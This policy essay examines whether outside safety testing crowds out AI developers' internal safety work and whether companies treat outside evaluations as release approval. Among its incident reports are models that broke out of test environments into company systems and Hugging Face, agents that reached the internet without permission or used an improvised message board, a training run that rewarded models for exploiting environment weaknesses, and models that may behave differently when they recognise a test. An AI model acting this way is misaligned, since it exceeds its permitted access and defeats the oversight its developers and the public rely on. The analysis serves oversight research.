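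Anthropic made its largest known transfer of staff into safety after METR's team had begun working inside the company, which counts against a simple account of crowding out. The evaluators may have encouraged the transfer, since METR had published its estimate only weeks before. But Amodei had been calling for slower development since September, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* he gave the speed of recent progress as one of his two reasons for changing his mind (Amodei, 2026).

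Anthropic's general record is harder to judge. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into a decision in ways that are not obvious to outsiders.

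### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three developers have disclosed much less about their staff. The main exception is Google DeepMind, whose AGI safety and alignment team wrote in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far that year. The team had therefore nearly doubled since the start of 2023. This was during AISI's first year, so it is weak evidence against an early fall in effort. The team did not say how fast the rest of the company had grown.

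Google DeepMind's reporting was weaker. In spring 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before it published a safety report on the model. It may have run the tests before release, but outsiders could not see the results when they would have been most useful.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares what each company had promised by December 2025. METR looked for nine elements, such as thresholds for dangerous abilities, protection against theft of the model and conditions for halting development. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all nine.

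Meta's framework is complete in that sense but covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Meta publishes no figures for the framework's staff or budget. In May 2025 NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk reviews of changes to products such as Instagram. Those reviews concern privacy and harm to users rather than catastrophic risks from AI models, but the plan shows that a company can cut human risk work even when no outside tester replaces it.

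xAI's framework had six of the nine elements. It lacked conditions for halting development, a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during tests, and a schedule for testing. It also describes procedures that the company "may utilize", which commits it to very little. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a published safety report, and researchers at competing companies criticised it for this. All of this happened before xAI had a testing agreement with the American centre, so government testing there can hardly have displaced strong internal work.

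### Why the trend can't separate the causes

Even if the developers had published full figures for every year since 2023, a rise or fall alone would not show the effect of outside testing, because several other things changed at about the same time.

Competition discourages developers from spending longer on safety. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Rising capability encourages developers to spend longer, because they have more to worry about with a model that can break into company networks than they did with a chatbot.

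California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice also now call for frameworks and risk assessments from developers, so a company may publish more simply because it has to. The US government also intervened directly in the summer of 2026. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, as Fortune (2026) reported. The companies didn't choose the suspension or the delay, though a chart of release dates might make them look like extra time for safety testing.

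The Hugging Face break-in led to letters from Congress, a hearing in the House of Commons, more internal monitoring and promises to host outside evaluators. Outside testing and internal effort both rose that autumn, but one did not necessarily cause the other.

These causes bias the comparison against finding crowding out. An accident tends to increase both internal and outside checking, while a race to release tends to reduce both, as it seems to have done at OpenAI in 2025. The two will therefore appear to rise and fall together even if each outside test slightly reduces what the developer does itself.

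Suppose an accident would have led a developer to add 50 safety staff, but managers add only 40 because outside evaluators are about to arrive. Internal staffing and outside testing both grow, so outside testing appears to complement internal safety work. Nobody outside the company could know that the evaluators had crowded out ten hires.

Developers also choose how much outside testing to accept. If those that are already careful accept more of it, evaluators may look more helpful than they are. The same problem arises with the federal workplace programme that admitted only firms with good safety records. But a company in trouble may invite evaluators in to restore its reputation, which would make them look less helpful than they are.

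### Developers tested more and less

Comparing developers in the same year removes some of these problems, because they all faced the same incidents and much of the same competition. If outside testing crowded out internal effort, we would expect internal safety work at the most heavily tested developers to have declined relative to the others.

| Developer | Agreement with the American centre | METR's nine elements, December 2025 | Risks covered besides cyber, chemical and biological |
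|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Since 2024 | 9 | Automated AI research; radiological and nuclear weapons |
| OpenAI | Since 2024 | 9 | AI that improves itself |
| Google DeepMind | By May 2026 | 9 | Automated AI research; manipulation; misalignment; radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Meta | Not among those known in May 2026 | 9 | None |
| xAI | By May 2026 | 6 | Loss of control; radiological and nuclear weapons |

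The table shows no sign that outside testing reduced developers' internal safety effort. Anthropic and OpenAI have had the most outside testing, and their frameworks are at least as complete as the others'. They have also published more about their incidents and monitoring. But both had frameworks by the end of 2023, before they had agreements with the American centre, so they were probably more concerned about these risks to begin with.

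OpenAI and Anthropic are a more useful comparison because both have worked with the British and American institutes since 2024. OpenAI closed several safety teams, but there are no comparable reports about Anthropic. Since the two companies had similar exposure to government testing, this difference suggests that leadership and commercial strategy mattered more than the testing did.

Google and xAI's agreements with the American centre are recent, so their internal safety work could eventually be compared before and after, with Meta as a rough control. Seven months is too short a period for that comparison, though, and the Hugging Face incident happened in the middle of it. AISI had no access to new American models for 17 days in autumn 2026, which was a natural experiment in losing an outside tester, but no developer has said whether its own staff did more testing during that time.

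### Risks that governments test and risks they don't

Comparing risks within each company is better still, because the company's leadership, budget and competitors are the same for every risk. If developers were leaving safety work to government testers, their own efforts on cyber and biological misuse should have weakened first.

The developers' safety frameworks suggest the reverse of crowding out, with internal effort concentrated on the risks that governments test most. All five developers cover cyber and biological risks, and none has dropped them as government testing has grown. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it removed persuasion from the risks it tracks most closely but kept the biological and cyber categories. Meta's commitments cover only the kinds of risk that governments test most. The clearest exception is Google DeepMind, which has added manipulation and misalignment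 to its framework.

The failures of 2026 fit the same pattern, because they involved monitoring and containment, which outsiders had hardly examined. The developers had measured how well their models could hack but had not properly contained them during the tests. Representative Casar's office wrote that OpenAI's answers revealed "improper sandboxing", meaning the test environment was not properly sealed off.

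Internal effort seems to have been strongest where outsiders also tested and weakest where they did not. Outside testers may keep developers attentive. Alternatively, governments and companies may both have started with the dangers that are easiest to describe and measure, in which case neither influenced the other much.

Another possible explanation is that outside testing draws internal work toward the subjects it covers and away from everything else. A safety team of 20 people might put 15 on biology and hacking because the results will go to AISI, leaving five for agent monitoring. Dangers that outsiders don't test would then get less attention, even though the team's total effort hadn't fallen and outsiders hadn't replaced anyone. TEPCO's staff behaved somewhat similarly when they concentrated on avoiding findings from peer reviewers. This explanation is also consistent with METR's complaint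 in January 2025 that frameworks and evaluators both focused too much on tests before release.

None of these explanations can be ruled out, because a framework records what a company has promised, not how many hours its staff spend on safety. There is also no agreed standard for how much effort would be enough. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found little stable scientific consensus on how to manage these risks, and practices that often conflict with established risk management. Two companies could both report 1,000 hours of biology testing but have done quite different work.

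### What the record supports

There is good evidence that OpenAI reduced some of its risk work in 2024 and 2025, but no good evidence that outside testing was the reason. So far, then, the evidence does not support the claim that developers have cut their own effort because others are checking. A weaker claim, that internal effort would have grown faster without outside testers, is untested and could be true even of Anthropic.

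The yearly record gives very little evidence about whether developers treat an outside test as sufficient. The frameworks mostly base decisions on the developer's own assessment, and mention third parties as a way to oversee the framework or help with evaluations. If a manager stopped asking questions after a reassuring report from AISI, neither a framework nor a headcount would show it. Detecting that form of crowding out requires examining individual release decisions.

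Internal responsibility has become harder to trace at some companies and easier at others. After the departures at OpenAI, Obsolete described the company's formal safety governance as both more important and more opaque. That opacity came from resignations and reorganisation, not from outside testing. At Anthropic, Amodei publicly explained the November delay and the conditions for extending it, which at least shows who is responsible for the decision.

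OpenAI's correspondence with Congress comes closest to a case of a company substituting an outside assessment for its own account. When Representative Casar asked about the July incidents, OpenAI referred him to the assessments by METR and Redwood Research as well as its own presentation and blog post. Casar complained that it had still not released the logs he had requested. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited reports that OpenAI may have limited the same independent audit. If so, the company was citing outside work whose scope it had helped to restrict. But it had also answered some of the questions itself and admitted mistakes, so this is weak evidence that anyone was avoiding responsibility.

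### Disclosures that would allow a real test

Researchers could learn much more from a few figures, provided each developer published them every quarter and kept the definitions the same:

- the number of people working on each kind of risk, and their share of all technical staff
- the share of computing power that goes to safety work
- the number of days internal testers had with the final version of each model before release
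- the number of serious faults in each subject that staff found first, and the number that outsiders found first
- the date on which the developer learned that outsiders would test a given subject

The last figure matters because a team can start to relax once it knows help is coming. Together, the figures would let researchers compare subjects before and after outsiders arrived. Suppose a developer's staff spend 1,000 hours a quarter on cyber risks and 500 on manipulation. AISI then announces a deep test of cyber abilities only. The next quarter, the developer spends 1,100 hours on cyber risks and 600 on manipulation, a rise of 10% in the tested subject and 20% in the other. If the two would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the outside test reduced the growth of internal cyber work by about 10 percentage points, or 100 hours.

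That assumption will sometimes be wrong, since a new model may be much better at hacking but no better at manipulation. Researchers would need many such comparisons across models and companies to trust the result. Hours also don't measure attention, so the number of faults that staff found first belongs on the list.

Companies could reasonably object that detailed staffing figures would help competitors. They could give the figures in confidence to an embedded evaluator, who would publish only the comparison. A parliamentary committee could also ask for the figures. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has opened an inquiry, with no closing date, that will examine how companies test for safety and will check what they say against independent evidence.

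## Do developers treat an outside test as permission to release?

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, executives decide whether to release a model and do not need an outside tester's approval. They may still give a reassuring outside report more weight than it deserves. The evidence on this comes from the rules for release decisions and from particular cases.

### Who makes the decision

At OpenAI, staff write one report on a model's dangerous abilities and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, reviews both reports and judges how much risk remains. It then advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy, as OpenAI explained in April 2025. Management makes the final decision, The Decoder noted.

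Outside experts can advise the group, but their opinions are only part of its evidence. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* mentions these experts under the label "Build trust" and gives as reasons for consulting them both informing OpenAI's own work and building confidence that it is keeping its commitments. An outside result could build that confidence without affecting OpenAI's own assessment.

The framework also lets OpenAI loosen its requirements, under certain conditions, if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It doesn't specify how bad an outside test result would have to be to stop a release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers outside experts' input and responsibility for managing risk in separate sections, which at least distinguishes advice from accountability.

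Under Anthropic's policy until February 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decided whether safeguards were good enough. The company asked outside experts for comments partly to improve its later assessments. It now makes its case in its risk reports. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses part of Anthropic's board, could request an outside review of the August report but had not done so when Mowshowitz discussed it in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR reviewed parts of the report that autumn.

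Under Google DeepMind's framework, a governance body inside the company decides on release. That body has to find the written safety case adequate before the general release of a model with a dangerous level of ability.

None of these procedures makes passing an outside test enough for release. But executives can still decide how much weight to give the result, and a written procedure can't show what persuaded them in a particular case.

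### How developers use outside results

OpenAI used outsiders as one source of advice on gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published in August 2025. Because anyone could retrain the model and OpenAI could not take it back, the company wanted to know whether a malicious actor could train it to reach the framework's "High" level in biology or hacking. OpenAI's staff tried to do this themselves, which took a lot of resources, and outsiders reviewed their method. METR, one of the reviewers, later published details of its recommendations and OpenAI's response. The review could not have replaced OpenAI's own work because it depended on the company's experiment.

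Other outside reviews appeared too late to affect a release. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026 and completed a report on 11 February about whether the model might sabotage the work people gave it. METR (2026) published its review on 12 March, after Anthropic had sent it a revised version of the report. METR's review of Anthropic's February case on automated research took even longer. METR found that this case rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) published its criticism on 8 May and expected Anthropic to update the public report. Both times, METR's work improved the company's written argument about a model that customers were already using.

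Executives can't treat a review written after launch as permission to release, but such a review can't prevent a bad release either. Outside evaluators' time with a model ranges from no access before release to more than 20 business days.

Opus 4.6 also shows what a reviewer can miss. In January 2026, an early version of the model got into a real organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic did not discover this until August, so METR could not have considered it in March. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 records in July and found three similar incidents, but overlooked some relevant records. Its staff noticed the gap while gathering material for METR, so the outside investigation led to much more internal work. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic extended the search to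 about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

A bad outside result also led Anthropic to do its own study of the test records. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of AISI's 43 runs. Anthropic published its study on 23 October, together with an independent report from AISI. Anthropic had already released the model, so the episode can't show whether it would have delayed a launch over the same result.

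Published summaries of pre-launch tests look more like reassurance than permission to release. A customer who reads METR's summary of its test of Claude Mythos 5.1 may assume the model passed, although METR had no standard for passing and did not approve the launch.

The best evidence that a developer treated an outside test as permission to release would be a case where executives overruled their own safety staff because the test result was good. No published case fits this description, though companies rarely disclose such disputes.

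### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's 186-page August risk report is a good case for judging how much a reader would miss by treating a review as a pass. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" in February to "low" because of the cybersecurity incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). So the company had become less confident before METR published anything about the report.

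In their review for METR, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. Someone looking for permission to release could read only the rating and miss the more important reason behind it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent most of the catastrophes that remain possible. Jurkovic and colleagues did not base their agreement mainly on the alignment training or the safeguards.

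Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that can cause one, tries to, and gets past the safeguards. If the chances of these are 1%, 10% and 50%, the overall risk is 0.05%. If the next model has a 50% chance of being capable enough, while its alignment and the safeguards stay the same, the risk rises to 2.5%, fifty times higher. The company would know it needed better alignment and safeguards before training that model if it had read the reasoning in the first review, but not if it had only recorded the review as a pass.

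Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem in its report. It lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models get larger. It also warns that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

The rating was also out of date by the time METR published its review. The report covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, about 14 weeks earlier. METR had already published a pre-launch evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September. An executive who cited the October review in favour of Opus 5.5 would have been relying on a judgement about different models.

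A one-word result would also hide how little evidence the reviewers had. They called their review "relatively lightweight" and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report, having agreed to the review before Anthropic offered evaluators wider access. Even so, examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were also not confident that the methods used would have revealed a higher risk.

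Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it did neither. METR made minor changes after comments from the company and changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for that. But if a developer has a veto, the public can't infer much from a series of favourable reviews, because any unfavourable ones might never have been published.

Outside testers with better access may still not reach a simpler verdict. METR had far more information for its November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

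Some evidence suggests that Anthropic did not treat METR's October review as permission to proceed. Six weeks later, it postponed pretraining its next model, partly to improve alignment. Amodei did not cite METR's criticism as a reason, so the review may have had nothing to do with the delay. But Anthropic did not use METR's agreement that the risk was low as a reason to proceed.

### What a pre-launch test leaves out

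The break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing models internally, before the stage when outsiders usually assess them. OpenAI wanted to measure how well the models could find and exploit security weaknesses. While trying to complete the tasks, the models also broke into some of OpenAI's own systems.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the company's technical report on the incident. Combined with METR's list of publications, it gives this sequence:

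1. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to.
2. On 26 June, METR published a summary of its pre-deployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.
3. On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents. The staff on call decided that they did not need to stop the evaluation.
4. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model broke into Hugging Face. The research model did most of it.

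There is no evidence that METR's evaluation influenced the staff on call, or that it was wrong about Sol. The dates show only that outsiders had just finished assessing one of the two models for release. OpenAI could not have learned from that assessment whether its own test environment would contain the model. The other model was for internal use only, so a test before public release would never have covered it.

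OpenAI also found that training may have encouraged the behaviour. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to look for weaknesses in their environment when the tools they were meant to use did not work. Some received rewards for results they got this way. An outsider who tests only the finished model might notice this behaviour but couldn't see how the model learned it or stop the training that strengthened it.

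In January 2025, METR warned about relying on pre-release tests and contrasted AI with cars and toys. Crash tests before sale make sense for a car because the main danger is to the people who use it. METR thought AI was more like research on dangerous pathogens, where governments require precautions long before there is a product to sell.

After the incident, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing the final version of a model could not have caught it. Like METR, it pointed to the dangers of internal use. It added that many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model, and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this argument, but the sequence of events supports its points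 about internal use and procedures.

The point about models recognising tests is harder to judge from this incident, because the models misbehaved during tests. But it matters whenever a model passes a test by behaving well. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, adds that outside evaluators lack the time and access to test rigorously.

OpenAI's rules had a similar gap. Its 2025 framework required safeguards before deployment for models at the "High" level, but required them during development only for models at the higher "Critical" level. OpenAI could therefore follow the framework and still have a dangerous model inside the company without the safeguards it would need for release.

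OpenAI responded by pausing its largest planned reinforcement learning run and preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also delayed its Astra model. These decisions count against the idea that OpenAI treated earlier outside tests as permission to carry on. But OpenAI made them after a serious, very public accident, when carrying on would have been hard to defend.

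Outside testing could start earlier. UK AISI has proposed testing at several points in a model's life, such as when it exceeds the previous best performance during training or when a developer connects it to new tools. Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Either approach would make it harder to describe a model as having passed once and for all, but wouldn't help much if staff saw the warnings and carried on, as OpenAI's staff did in June. OpenAI wrote that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

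### Legal protection for passing

Some proposals would give a developer legal protection for passing an outside assessment. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general authorise private organisations to certify AI models. A developer with a certified model would have had a stronger defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage.

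Dean Ball (2025) made a similar proposal in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The government would license private bodies to set standards. Developers that chose to be certified by those bodies would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people caused by misusing their models.

An example with invented figures shows how such protection could help or hurt. Suppose an accident would cost a developer $1 billion in damages, and the developer can take three steps to make it less likely.

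| Safety work | Cost | Chance of an accident afterwards | Expected damages avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2% | – |
| First step | $6 million | 1% | $10 million |
| Second step | $4 million | 0.5% | $5 million |
| Third step | $4 million | 0.25% | $2.5 million |

Without certification, the developer takes the first two steps, because each saves more than it costs, and skips the third. Its total expected cost is $15 million, with $10 million for safety work and $5 million in expected damages.

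Now suppose that a certificate requires only the first step and protects the developer from all damages. The developer spends $6 million and stops. The chance of an accident is 1%, twice as high as without the certificate. The developer does no more than the standard requires, much as TEPCO did with a regulatory minimum, but here the protection from damages is an added reason to stop.

If the certificate requires all three steps, the developer pays $14 million and owes no damages. That is still cheaper than going without the certificate, so the developer takes the third step, and the chance of an accident falls to 0.25%.

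Supporters can therefore reply that a demanding certificate would get more safety work out of developers than lawsuits do. They can add that lawsuits are a weak threat in the worst cases, because a catastrophe could cause far more harm than any company could pay for. A certifier can also tell a developer in advance what counts as reasonable care, which courts decide only after somebody has suffered.

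Ball's version also limits the protection. A developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent would lose it, and a certifier could withdraw it from a developer that broke the rules. The government could revoke the licence of a certifier that ignored violations. These limits would deter a developer from hiding a known danger but would do less to make it search for unknown ones, because failing to search beyond an approved standard is unlikely to count as gross negligence.

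Much therefore depends on whether certifiers can write a demanding standard and keep it up to date. If developers choose and pay their certifiers, the certifiers have a reason to be lenient, as the auditors in Gujarat did. The science may also be too immature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. A certificate issued under these conditions would protect the developer in court but provide little information about the danger.

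Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them. A law based on this approach could limit a developer's legal protection to the claims evaluators had confirmed, and only while the model and its use stayed the same. That would make it harder to treat a good result on one danger as a pass on all of them. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Legal protection would mostly add weight to favourable findings.

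In 2026, Anthropic circulated a bill in Congress that would have helped developers in a different way. Politico published the confidential draft in October. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and to block a model the government would have had to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would also have overridden some state laws.

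Together, these terms could turn the federal requirements into a ceiling even without protection from lawsuits. Suppose an evaluator found that a model's safeguards were weak and would probably fail within a year. The government might be unable to prove that a catastrophe was imminent, and states might no longer have the power to require stronger safeguards. In that case, the developer could legally release the model despite the evaluator's finding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the draft was stronger in some ways than a bill already before Congress, but not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

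Complaints from Nathan Calvin, one of the critics, included the bill and two changes to Anthropic's own rules. He objected that the company had dropped its promise to slow down or stop alone if it could not show that the risk was acceptable, and that its additional compliance framework had no binding provisions on internal use of models. Dario Amodei replied that both changes were necessary for flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill better, but argued that its overall record included choices that favoured safety to its own disadvantage, such as supporting California's SB 53 when regulation was unpopular.

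A high bar for blocking a model also has a reasonable purpose, because officials who could stop a launch on thin evidence might use that power against a company they disliked. But that concern is about federal power, and it does not explain why states should be unable to ask for more. Anthropic has called the wording on state law "not precise enough" and said it will rewrite it. If the new version leaves states free to set stricter safety requirements, developers will have less reason to treat the federal evaluation as enough.
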